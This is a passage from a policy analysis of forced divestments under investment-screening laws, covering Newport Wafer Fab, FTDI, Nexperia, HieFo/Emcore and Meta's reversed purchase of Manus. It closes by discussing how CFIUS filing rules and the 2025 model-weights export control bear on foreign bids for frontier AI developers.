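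The judges also found that the order broke the law by not properly stating the minister's reasons, which the Act requires of a final order. They called the stated reasons "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive", but upheld the order because the minister's file showed that he did have reasons. CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime* contrasts this with merger cases, in which a badly reasoned decision is invalid.

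The court accepted that conditions on FTDI's management would reduce the risk, but gave "a high degree of respect" to the minister's conclusion that only a sale would reduce it enough. No appeal court seems to have ruled on the case.

The FTDI order lists two risks: the transfer of technology to China, and the disruption of critical infrastructure that used the company's products. But according to the judgment, officials had advised the minister that a final order would be neither necessary nor proportionate to deal with the technology risk. They recommended a sale only because of the infrastructure risk, and even then the Treasury disagreed. Someone who read only the order would think that technology transfer had helped to justify the sale. The two risks in the Newport notice may not have carried equal weight either.

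Nexperia would probably have lost. Its main argument was that forcing a sale was disproportionate given the remedies it had offered, and the same argument failed in both cases. Its point about the two earlier high-level reviews was stronger than LetterOne's reliance on one official's remark in a meeting. But neither review was a clearance under the NSI Act, and a court would have been reluctant to stop a minister from changing his mind about national security.

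British judges look more closely at these decisions than American judges can. They decide for themselves whether an order is proportionate, and they see the secret evidence, with security-cleared lawyers arguing the buyer's side in closed hearings. This has not yet helped a buyer, but two cases are a small sample, and in both the government could point to a link between the owners and a rival state.

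### Who pays for a forced sale

Bidders know when an owner has to sell, so they can offer less. LetterOne had planned to keep Upp until at least 2028. By August 2023 it had one viable offer left, from Virgin Media O2, a British telecommunications company. It sold Upp in September for what it considered far less than Upp was worth. The government can give financial help after a final order, but it refused LetterOne's request.

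LetterOne argued that human rights law entitled it to the fair market value. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *L1T FM Holdings* (2025). It noted that LetterOne had run an open sale, chosen its buyer and kept the proceeds, and that Parliament had chosen not to include a compensation scheme in the Act, though it had done so in some other laws. The court added that calculating a fair value would be slow and might delay sales that national security required.

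The Supreme Court heard LetterOne's appeal on this question on November 10, 2026, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* (2026), but it had not ruled by late November. The appeal concerns only money, so Upp's sale will stand either way. If LetterOne wins, future governments may have to pay the difference between the forced price and the market price. That could make it expensive to reverse the purchase of a very valuable company, which would give ministers more reason to act before a deal closes.

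### The Netherlands steps in at Nexperia

Three years after the Newport order, the government of the Netherlands, where Nexperia is based, concluded that it also had a problem with the company's Chinese owner. A Dutch minister and a Dutch court intervened within days of each other.

| | The minister's order | The court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The Minister of Economic Affairs | Members of Nexperia's own board |
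| Legal basis | The Goods Availability Act | Dutch company law |
| First step | September 30, 2025 | October 2025 |
| Effect | The minister could block or reverse company decisions | The chief executive lost his post, and Wingtech lost its voting majority |
| Position in November 2026 | Suspended since November 19, 2025 | Still in force |

The Goods Availability Act is an emergency law meant to keep essential goods available, and no Dutch government had used it since 1952. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited "serious governance shortcomings" that threatened to deprive Europe of important technology and production. A later government statement accused the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Zhang also controls Wingtech.

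The order gave the minister a veto over decisions that might harm Nexperia or its future in Europe. It did not take the company away from Wingtech or stop production. Like a forced sale, a veto can stop a transfer that has not yet happened, but it is much quicker to impose and easier to lift.

In a separate court case, board members asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, to investigate how Zhang was running Nexperia. In October 2025 the court suspended him, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares through a subsidiary but no longer held a majority of the votes.

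On February 11, 2026, the court ordered a full investigation and kept these measures in place. It found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation because he expected sanctions, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. He had also stopped following agreements with the economics ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. The court found good reasons to doubt how he had run the company but had not yet decided whether there was mismanagement. It added that the minister's order had played no role in its ruling.

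### China's response

Within days of the Dutch order, China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites. The controls were powerful because Nexperia produced wafers in Europe and sent many of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for assembly and testing. About 70% of its shipments came from that plant before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

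The chips are cheap and simple, but a carmaker that has qualified one supplier's part cannot quickly switch to another. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda cut production in North America. The Dutch order was meant to keep Nexperia's chips available in Europe, but its first visible result was a shortage.

China began to allow supplies again after reaching a trade deal with the United States. On November 19, 2025, the Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended his seven-week-old order and called China's steps "a show of goodwill".

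Retaliation was probably a major reason the Netherlands backed down, but the United States was also involved. Under American export rules, Nexperia risked being treated like its parent company, Wingtech, which was on an export blacklist, and the Dutch government was trying to win an exemption. China had also agreed to restore supplies before the Dutch suspended anything. Wingtech did not get Nexperia back, because the court's measures did not depend on the minister.

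After the court suspended Zhang, Nexperia's Chinese operations broke away from the European and Southeast Asian ones. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers to China, so the Chinese side is building its own supply. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes the Chinese unit's top executive as saying that it reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it used to get from the Chinese operations.

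The dispute has since moved into the courts of both countries. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. In August Wingtech announced that the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan in assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment business. In Amsterdam, Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Nexperia alleges that they built a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects all the allegations (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

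On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. It called Wingtech's conduct an "abuse of law". Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The company plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. If Chinese courts agree, Wingtech may have to choose between obeying the Dutch order and enforcing a Chinese one.

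The court also confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for new investors in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest to outsiders, which it calls "expropriation". The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or split Nexperia, but warn that returning control to Wingtech could threaten Nexperia's ability to operate because of export controls in several countries.

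### Acting after the owner has moved in

The British government had less to undo than the Dutch government did. Newport was a single factory that Nexperia had owned for little more than a year, and another chipmaker could take it over as it stood. By 2025, Wingtech had owned Nexperia for more than five years, and Wingtech's controlling shareholder was running Nexperia. When the court removed him, the managers in China sided with him. Neither a new director nor an administrator in the Netherlands could enforce their instructions at the Dongguan plant.

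The Netherlands had no general screening law when Wingtech bought Nexperia, so it had to rely on an emergency law and a lawsuit. The lawsuit has lasted much longer than the order issued under the emergency law, but governments cannot count on having such a lawsuit, because this one depended on board members who were willing to take their own chief executive to court. If Wingtech had already replaced them, there might have been nobody inside the company to bring the case.

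Newport also shows that a forced sale does not automatically provoke retaliation. China is not known to have restricted exports over the British order. One likely reason is that it had less to withhold, since the factory was in Wales and the British government was not trying to run Nexperia as a whole. In the Dutch case, most of Nexperia's finished products passed through a plant in China, so China could put pressure on the Netherlands by restricting that plant's exports. Carmakers in other countries suffered much of the harm.

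A frontier AI developer with its staff and data centers in its home country would be less exposed to retaliation by the buyer's government than Nexperia was. That government could still retaliate against other companies or withhold supplies that the developer's chipmakers need. Delay would be a harder problem for the developer's own government. Britain took 16 months to order the sale of Newport and almost three years to order the sale of FTDI. An owner with access to a developer's systems could copy its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, in far less time.

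## Emcore, 2026: a $2.9 million purchase reversed after 20 months

On January 2, 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo, a small chipmaker in Alhambra, California, to sell the chip business it had bought from Emcore 20 months earlier. HieFo had paid only $2.9 million and had not told CFIUS about the purchase. The order was much more detailed than the British notice on Newport, especially about how HieFo had to protect the technology until it found a buyer.

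### Former employees buy the chip business

Emcore, based in New Jersey, mainly sold navigation equipment to the aerospace and defense industry. On April 30, 2024, it sold its chip business and the related factory operations to HieFo. HieFo paid $2.92 million and took over some liabilities, as Emcore (2024) announced two days later.

The deal was a management buy-out led by Genzao Zhang, a former vice president of engineering at Emcore, who founded HieFo with Harry Moore. HieFo acquired equipment, contracts, intellectual property and inventory, and rehired key scientists, engineers and operators, according to Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns*.

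The factory resumed production on August 23, 2024, nearly four months after the sale, according to PIC Magazine's *HieFo indium phosphide fab resumes production*. Its products included a new chip design for faster data links. In March 2025, HieFo (2025) announced new lasers. So HieFo was developing the technology further as well as running the factory.

### What indium phosphide chips do

Indium phosphide is a compound semiconductor, like the gallium nitride in the Aixtron case. Unlike silicon, it emits light efficiently, and it does so at the wavelengths that travel farthest through optical fiber. Manufacturers use it for the lasers in optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Data centers need large numbers of these modules to connect their computers.

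HieFo made two main kinds of chip, according to Semtech (2026), the American chipmaker that later bought the company. The first, the gain chip, produces the light in tunable lasers, which have an adjustable wavelength. These lasers are used in "coherent" links, which can carry a lot of data over long distances because they encode it in the timing of the light waves as well as their brightness. The second, the distributed feedback laser, stays at one wavelength and is used in simpler links that transmit data by varying the light's brightness.

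### How CFIUS learned of the purchase

HieFo filed with CFIUS only after the committee's team for non-notified transactions had investigated the deal, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*. The Treasury did not explain how the team found the deal. It may not have been hard to find, because Emcore was publicly traded and had published the buyer's name and the price. Still, the review that led to the order began at least eight months after the purchase, since CFIUS counts the case under 2025.

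The Treasury did not accuse HieFo of skipping a mandatory filing. If filing was voluntary, HieFo broke no rule by not filing, but it had no safe harbor. In its statement, the Treasury advised companies to consider carefully whether their deals might fall under CFIUS's jurisdiction, and invited the public to send tips.

Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* (2026) notes that orders to undo a completed purchase are still rare. But the Emcore order was Trump's second in six months, after the one on Jupiter Systems.

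### A Chinese citizen in control

HieFo, a Delaware company, bought an American business from another American company. The President could intervene because HieFo counted as a foreign person. It was "controlled by a citizen of the People's Republic of China", according to the White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of Emcore Corporation by HieFo Corporation*.

The order does not name the Chinese citizen it refers to. Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) describes HieFo as co-founded and led by a Chinese citizen, which suggests that the order means Genzao Zhang. The order mentions no Chinese company, fund or agency, whereas in the Lattice case the government traced the buyer's money to a Chinese state-backed company.

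CFIUS treats anyone who is not a US national as foreign, including permanent residents, so a founder who has lived in California for decades can bring a company under its jurisdiction. But citizenship only explains why CFIUS could review the purchase, and the President did not publish his evidence that HieFo might threaten national security.

Emcore, whose present owners bought it in February 2025, said in *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* that HieFo could not resolve CFIUS's concerns about its "ownership and control". That phrase could refer to the founder or to other investors. The order also covers HieFo's "foreign person shareholders", although that may just be standard wording.

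The order banned HieFo's affiliates from owning the business but exempted US nationals who were on HieFo's board on November 26, 2025. The fixed date prevented HieFo from adding directors later to take advantage of the exemption. The exempted directors could perhaps have bought the business themselves if CFIUS had not objected, which suggests that officials were worried about foreign ownership rather than about everyone who ran HieFo.

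### The two stated risks

The Treasury's first concern was that HieFo could gain access to Emcore's intellectual property, know-how and expertise. The leader of the buy-out had been one of Emcore's senior engineers and must already have known a lot about the technology. But unlike an employee, an owner can license the company's patents or decide to share its designs with a foreign partner, so the purchase probably changed what HieFo's founders could do with the technology more than what they knew about it.

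The other concern was that HieFo might divert its indium phosphide chips away from the United States, for example by giving priority to customers abroad. HieFo was a small company, and the world's largest indium phosphide wafer factory is in Texas, so the United States would still have had a domestic supply. But the government evidently wanted more. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) signed a letter of intent to give the Texas factory's owner, Coherent, up to $50 million to expand production.

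HieFo could have replied that it had restarted the Alhambra factory, and that without the purchase there might have been no supply to divert. It is not known whether anyone else wanted to buy the business in 2024. The Treasury named no military use or government customer for the chips, so the public case for the order is weak.

### Protecting the technology until the sale

The order set a timetable for the sale and for the safeguards around it:

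| When | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| Immediately | HieFo had to stop giving outsiders access to the business's technical information, computer systems, products, records and US facilities |
| Within 7 days | HieFo had to put in place any access controls that CFIUS considered necessary |
| Every week | HieFo had to certify that it was complying and describe its progress toward a sale |
| At least 30 days before a sale | HieFo had to name the buyer, so that CFIUS could object |
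| Within 180 days, by July 1, 2026 | HieFo had to sell everything it had bought, unless CFIUS extended the deadline |
| Immediately after the sale | HieFo had to certify that it had destroyed or handed over the intellectual property, including all copies |
| Within 90 days of that certification | CFIUS had to finish checking that the sale was complete |

Government employees could inspect HieFo's computers, copy its records and interview its staff. CFIUS could also demand audits at no cost to itself.

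The access ban covered products as well as information, so HieFo may have needed CFIUS's permission even to ship chips to customers. A potential buyer would also have needed permission to visit the factory or study its technical records. CFIUS could approve such exceptions in writing, which gave it a great deal of influence over HieFo's daily business.

But the ban applied only to people who were not "personnel of HieFo", so the company's own staff kept their access. That would include the Chinese citizen who controlled HieFo, if that person worked there. The exemption was practical, because a chip factory cannot run without its engineers, and shutting it down would have interrupted the supply that the government wanted to protect. The order allowed CFIUS to impose further conditions, so CFIUS may have privately restricted what particular people could see.

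A stricter approach would have put someone else in charge until the sale, as an American court later did with Jupiter Systems. The owner would have lost control, but employees could still have copied files.

### An American company buys HieFo

Semtech, a chipmaker based in Camarillo, California, announced on March 3, 2026, that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash. CFIUS had reviewed the sale and had not objected. The announcement came 60 days after the order and four months before the deadline, whereas Nexperia took 16 months to sell Newport. Unless CFIUS shortened the 30-day wait, HieFo must have named Semtech as the buyer by about the start of February.

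Semtech paid more than eleven times what HieFo had paid for the business. The prices are not directly comparable, because Semtech bought a working factory and the designs HieFo had developed since 2024. Demand from data centers was also growing quickly. Still, a forced sale does not always mean a low price like the one LetterOne got when it had to sell the British broadband company Upp.

Semtech bought all of HieFo, including the former Emcore business. Read literally, the order prohibited HieFo from owning that business, whoever owned HieFo. CFIUS seems to have accepted a change in HieFo's ownership instead, which makes sense because the order was aimed at foreign control. Selling the whole company also avoided the difficulty of separating out the intellectual property associated with the Emcore business, which HieFo had to give up. HieFo's engineers had spent 20 months building on that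 technology, so it would have been hard to tell which newer designs the order covered.

By the July 1 deadline, Semtech, an American company, had owned the business for four months. It was hiring and investing at Alhambra to expand production, according to Semiconductor Today's *Semtech expands data-center portfolio by acquiring HieFo for $34m* (2026). CFIUS had to confirm to HieFo in writing that the sale was complete, but it did not have to publish the confirmation.

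### What the sale could not recover

The sale dealt well with the concern about supply. An American company now owns the factory and decides who gets its chips.

The order was less able to reverse the transfer of knowledge. HieFo could transfer its patents to a new owner, and CFIUS could check whether copies of technical files remained on the computers it knew about. But no audit can prove that nobody kept a copy somewhere else. The order gave officials access to HieFo's premises only in the United States, so checking for copies abroad would have been harder.

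The order also could not erase what HieFo's founders and engineers knew, and it did not forbid them to join or start a competitor. Trade secret law and export controls still limit what they may do with that knowledge, but no one can enforce those laws until someone notices a violation.

The order also came too late to prevent any transfer of technology to China during the previous 20 months, and a sale could not undo one. There is no public evidence that HieFo made such a transfer. CFIUS may have restricted access during its review, but it has not disclosed any such measure.

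A forced sale protects know-how mainly by preventing the former owner from seeing later designs. This helps more when the technology changes quickly and the old knowledge is hard to use. Someone who leaves a chip factory with its technical files still needs expensive equipment, experienced staff and a lot of trial and error to make the same chips. Copied model weights would work immediately on suitable computers, so a late order to sell an AI developer would protect much less.

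### Small purchases and the incentive to stay silent

A company that needs money or wants to leave a market may sell sensitive technology cheaply, so a low price is weak evidence that the risk is low. Paul, Weiss therefore warns that CFIUS may take an interest in small asset purchases and in sales that result from restructuring or bankruptcy, if they give the buyer a way to obtain sensitive capabilities or data.

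HieFo bought assets from Emcore rather than shares in it, but this also did not exempt the deal from review. CFIUS can review an asset purchase if the assets together make up a business, as this factory did with its equipment, contracts and intellectual property. Buying one used machine from Emcore would normally not have counted. The rule prevents buyers from avoiding review by buying a company's useful parts instead of the company itself.

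The case gives buyers less reason to report their deals than the order might suggest. HieFo had to give up its business, but Semtech paid $34 million for the company. A buyer who mainly wants to learn a technology may risk not reporting a deal if the worst result is a forced sale at a good price. Fines for not reporting can deter such a buyer, but they apply only when filing is mandatory. For a purchase as small as HieFo's, the maximum fine would be $5 million, which is more than the $2.9 million purchase price.

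## Manus, 2026: China reverses the sale of an AI developer

On April 27, 2026, China prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta had owned the company, which was based in Singapore, for four months. Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as researching a market, with little human help. No other case comes closer to a foreign bid for a frontier AI developer, although the government was Chinese, the buyer was American and the sellers were willing.

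### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in Beijing in 2022. Its first product was a browser extension that let people use several companies' AI models in one place (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). In 2023 the founders added a company in Singapore and another in Beijing for research and development, according to *Steering the Ship*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The Manus agent came out in March 2025 and quickly became famous. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company.

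Since January 2025, American rules have prohibited American investors from making some investments in Chinese AI companies and required them to report others. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains that investors responded by asking startups with Chinese origins to close their Chinese companies, move key staff abroad and stop serving Chinese customers.

Manus took similar steps in the summer of 2025. It moved its headquarters to Singapore, cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40, and relocated those who remained, according to Asia Times. It also blocked visitors in China from its website. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

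On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company published the price, which reporters put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The deal closed the same month, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the law firm O'Melveny.

### The founders and the exit restriction

On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that it would work with other departments to assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers, outbound investment, data transfers and acquisitions. The ministry did not accuse anyone of breaking these rules.

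In March, Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao met officials in Beijing from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency. Afterwards the two men reportedly could not leave the country. Asia Times describes this as a ban, but the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had only advised two executives to stay for the time being, according to a Chinese lawyer's analysis published by Chambers, a legal directory. On April 2 the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the situation.

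Even informal, such advice is hard to refuse. It also let China influence the deal without any power over companies in Singapore or the United States, because the two founders were already in Beijing. China published no interim order like the one in the Qualcomm case, and Meta had already completed the purchase. But Meta had bought Manus partly for its people, so keeping the founders in China reduced the value of what it owned.

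### China's review law

The order came from the office that runs reviews under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021. The office is based at the NDRC, which leads the review system with the commerce ministry.

*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that foreign investors must file before they invest in military-related businesses or take control of a business in other important sectors, including information technology, internet services and "key technologies". As in the United States, control does not require a majority of the shares. Enough influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology can count. The Measures also cover shares bought on a stock exchange, so a hostile bidder could not avoid review by buying on the open market.

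The three stages of a review can take 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one. They can clear the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already completed a prohibited purchase, it must give up the shares or assets and restore the situation before the purchase.

China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final and bars lawsuits against them, whereas the United States and Britain allow limited court review.

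O'Melveny suggests that China chose the Measures over the other laws it had considered because they allowed officials to act quickly, without evidence of harm to competition or published reasoning. Merger law would have required both, and export controls and data rules cannot undo a change of ownership. The Manus case was the first in which China used the Measures to order the reversal of a completed deal, according to O'Melveny.

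### A decision of one sentence

The published decision is a single sentence. In Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the state news agency's English version, the office prohibits "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and orders the parties to revoke the deal. Most of what people believe about the case comes from other sources:

| Question | Answer in the decision | Where the usual answer comes from |
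|---|---|---|
| Who was the buyer? | None | The companies' announcements |
| What was the risk to national security? | None | State media and lawyers |
| Why did Chinese law apply to a Singapore company? | Only that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations" | Lawyers' reconstructions |
| Should the companies have filed? | None | Experts quoted in state media |
| How and when should the parties undo the deal? | None | Later news reports |

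The British notice on Newport Wafer Fab was also short, but it at least named two risks.

Several lawyers translate the decision as a ban on acquiring "the Manus project", rather than shares in a particular company. O'Melveny takes the word "project" as a sign that China was looking past the Singapore company to the Chinese business behind it. On this reading, the project was the team, the software and the product, which stayed much the same when the headquarters moved. The Chambers analysis reaches a similar conclusion, but notes that the decision does not define what the project included.

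Xinhua's translation makes this reading less certain because the "project" there is the acquisition, not Manus. The word may just be an official term for a deal, and lawyers may have read too much into it.

### The legal link to China

China needed a legal basis for reviewing an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. The Measures apply to foreigners who invest in China "directly or indirectly", and lawyers have proposed different explanations of how the Manus deal could fit that description.

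Zhong Lun argues that Manus moved its technology, data and research team out of China without the necessary approvals. It concludes that these still belonged to a Chinese company, so Meta was indirectly investing in China when it bought them. This argument holds only if Manus needed those approvals, and no Chinese authority has publicly found that it did. Morgan Lewis points out that China's list of controlled technologies does not specifically mention AI agents or large language models. Manus may still have needed other approvals, such as for outbound investment or data transfers.

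The deal may have had a simpler link to China. Zhong Lun writes that Manus's Chinese companies still existed, although Morgan Lewis describes the original one as dissolved. If Meta's purchase included a Chinese subsidiary, Meta was indirectly buying a Chinese company, just as the bidder for Aixtron would have acquired a Californian one.

President Obama prohibited only the purchase of Aixtron's American business, whereas China ordered the reversal of the whole Manus deal, apparently because Manus had developed its technology in China. Section 721 probably would not cover the sale of an American startup that had already moved all its operations abroad.

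### What Meta had bought

Manus made software for directing large language models and was not a frontier AI developer. Its software plans the work and lets the models use tools such as a web browser. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, told Chinese state television that Manus breaks a user's task into parts and assigns them to different models. Those models came from other companies, mostly Western ones, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026).

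When Manus launched, critics asked whether its software was a technical breakthrough or a clever combination of existing models and tools. The company published too few details to settle the question, according to *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article. A Chinese government-affiliated researcher later mentioned "model training" at Manus, so it may have trained some models, but there is no sign that it trained any frontier models.

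Meta acquired software, an experienced team and a fast-growing group of paying users, but not the weights of a leading model. China reversed the sale anyway, so it would probably be even less willing to let a foreign buyer take over one of its best model developers. The case is much weaker evidence about the United States or Britain. Both have reversed completed chip deals, but neither made this decision or claims the same power over companies that have moved abroad.

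### Separating Manus from Meta

*Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened* (Ren, 2026) reports that by April, Meta had built Manus into some of its tools and its employees were using it on internal projects. O'Melveny compared undoing the deal to unscrambling eggs, but the companies separated about four months after the order.

Since the beginning of June, Meta has barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). An internal memo also told Meta's employees to stop using Manus and move their projects to Meta's own systems, according to Barchart, an investment site. Cutting off Manus's access protected Meta's information, but China was apparently worried that Meta would obtain Manus's technology, which Meta had already had five months to study.

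**Ownership.** The founders first tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Earlier investors then took over the effort. In August a person close to Manus told Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, that the main former shareholders had bought the company from Meta for $2 billion. They included the Chinese technology company Tencent and two investment firms, ZhenFund and HSG.

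Meta thus seems to have recovered most or all of what it paid, but missed a large gain. Manus's annualized revenue had reportedly risen from $100 million to about $500 million by June, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion. Two Chinese investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, led the round.

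On August 11, Manus told its users that it would delete some of the data they had generated since Meta bought the company. Affected users could back up their data on August 23 and restore it two days later, according to *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), an article in China Daily. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" but did not name them. Because the deletion applied only to some users, it may have had more to do with other countries' data rules than with the Chinese order.

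**Staff and code.** Manus became independent again on September 1, and its three co-founders still lead it. Four weeks later it released a new version built on its own new framework for running agents, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026). Manus must therefore have kept its software and enough engineers to develop it. It is not publicly known how many employees stayed at Meta or whether Meta kept copies of the code. Meta has since released its own agent app, Muse, but there is no public evidence that it uses Manus's code.

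Chinese law provides for officials to supervise the reversal of a sale like Manus's, but they have not published what they checked. The Emcore order, by contrast, set out its checks publicly.

The separation did not quite restore the earlier situation. Benchmark is not among the buyers Caixin named or the investors announced in October, so American investors may now own less of Manus than before the sale. The company is also returning to China. It is building a product team there and working with Chinese model makers, and all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong stock listing in 2027 or later.

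Several things made the separation easier. Meta had owned Manus for only a few months, the founders were still in charge, and former shareholders had the money to buy the company back. Meta also chose to comply, although it maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law". Morgan Lewis argues that China's ability to enforce such an order depends on the parties' remaining ties to the country, such as the buyer's revenue and suppliers or the founders' families. A buyer with no business in China might have ignored the order if the founders also had no reason to return.

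Manus's most valuable assets were people, users and software that needed constant improvement, and most of these could leave Meta together. The sale of a frontier AI developer would be harder to undo, because the buyer could secretly keep the model weights.

### Why China intervened

Chinese officials have not explained the decision, but several commentaries in state-affiliated media describe it mainly as a way to protect technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. One, by a social media account affiliated with state television, quotes a lawyer on the risk of losing important algorithms, the engineers who developed them, and sensitive data. Zhong Lun adds that Meta owned popular messaging and social media apps but lacked an agent that could work across them, so the purchase would have helped an American competitor fill that gap.

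The concern about engineers is the most convincing of these, since Manus's core team had developed its skills in China. The data argument is weaker, because Manus had blocked Chinese visitors months before the sale. Others could probably reproduce Manus's technology, too. Meta built its own agent soon after losing the company, and many Chinese companies now offer competing products.

Others have wondered whether China issued the order to gain leverage in negotiations with the United States. Ren points out that it came only weeks before a planned meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, when the two governments were already negotiating over investment. But there is little evidence for this apart from the timing, and China had begun examining the deal in January. Manus would also have given China little leverage, since the American government hardly reacted to the order, perhaps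 because some officials had their own doubts about the purchase. China did not later withdraw the order, whereas it eased its restrictions on Nexperia's exports after a trade deal.

China may have aimed the order mostly at other founders. Chinese commentators call moving a Chinese startup to Singapore to escape both Chinese and American rules "Singapore washing". Zhou Mi warned that more companies might do the same if the government let Manus succeed. Zhu Youping, a researcher at an NDRC institute, described the decision as a ban on evading regulation, not on expanding abroad. Three days before the order, Bloomberg reported that China was considering whether to make leading AI startups get approval before accepting American investment.

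A wish to warn other founders would explain why China went to such trouble over a company that had no leading model of its own. It also fits the restriction on the founders' travel, which would worry other entrepreneurs more than a fine on Meta would. Still, the commentaries appeared after the decision and were also meant to reassure foreign investors, so they may not reflect what officials discussed beforehand. Deterring founders is also compatible with protecting technology, because fewer such sales would keep more of it in China.

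American investors want Chinese founders to cut their ties to China, but after this warning, doing so may attract the attention of Chinese regulators. Morgan Lewis expects the order to make American officials more suspicious too. If China can still reverse the sale of a company that has moved to Singapore, American officials have a reason to keep treating that company as Chinese.

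## How the screening rules apply to a frontier AI developer

The American government could review a foreign bid for a frontier AI developer in the United States without the kind of disputed legal link that China needed to reach Manus, which had moved to Singapore. Section 721 covers any purchase that could give a foreign person control of a US business, so the President could block the bid even if no American law mentioned AI.

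The legal classification of AI models affects whether the parties must file before closing and whether CFIUS can review a stake that does not bring control. Wilson Sonsini notes that most deals CFIUS can review do not require a filing.

### Two ways for a model to become a critical technology

Since October 2020, the duty to file has depended partly on whether the target would need a license to export its critical technology to the buyer, as the law firm Cooley (2020) explains. The law firm Carter Ledyard adds that the test covers the buyer's owners. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the test by bidding through a subsidiary in a friendlier country.

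CFIUS's definition of critical technologies, which Steptoe summarizes, includes two categories that could apply to an AI model. One covers items that the Commerce Department puts on its export control list for certain reasons, including regional stability. The other covers "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4817). According to Linklaters' *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update*, Commerce now calls these "Section 1758 technologies" because Congress never defined "emerging" or "foundational".

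The government has used both legal routes to control AI models, once in 2025 and once in 2026. Neither control is still in force.

### The 2025 listing of model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added some AI model weights to its export control list. The entry, 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the bureau explained that it used training computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. It chose to control weights because anyone who steals them can copy them and send them anywhere at once. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

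The rule required a license to export model weights to any destination, and the agency would normally refuse one. But companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could receive weights without a license if they met security conditions. The rule did not restrict people who only used a model through an app or a programming interface.

The agency listed the weights for reasons of regional stability, which would have made them a critical technology. A Chinese company buying into a developer of such a model would therefore probably have had to file with CFIUS.

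On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement did not end the rule, though many accounts say it did. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had only begun rescinding it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

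CFIUS's filing test is whether the developer would need authorization to export the weights, not whether Commerce would punish it for exporting them without authorization. Read literally, the test may have continued to cover the weights while Commerce acted as if the control did not exist. It is unclear whether CFIUS read the test that way, but a cautious investor had reason to file.

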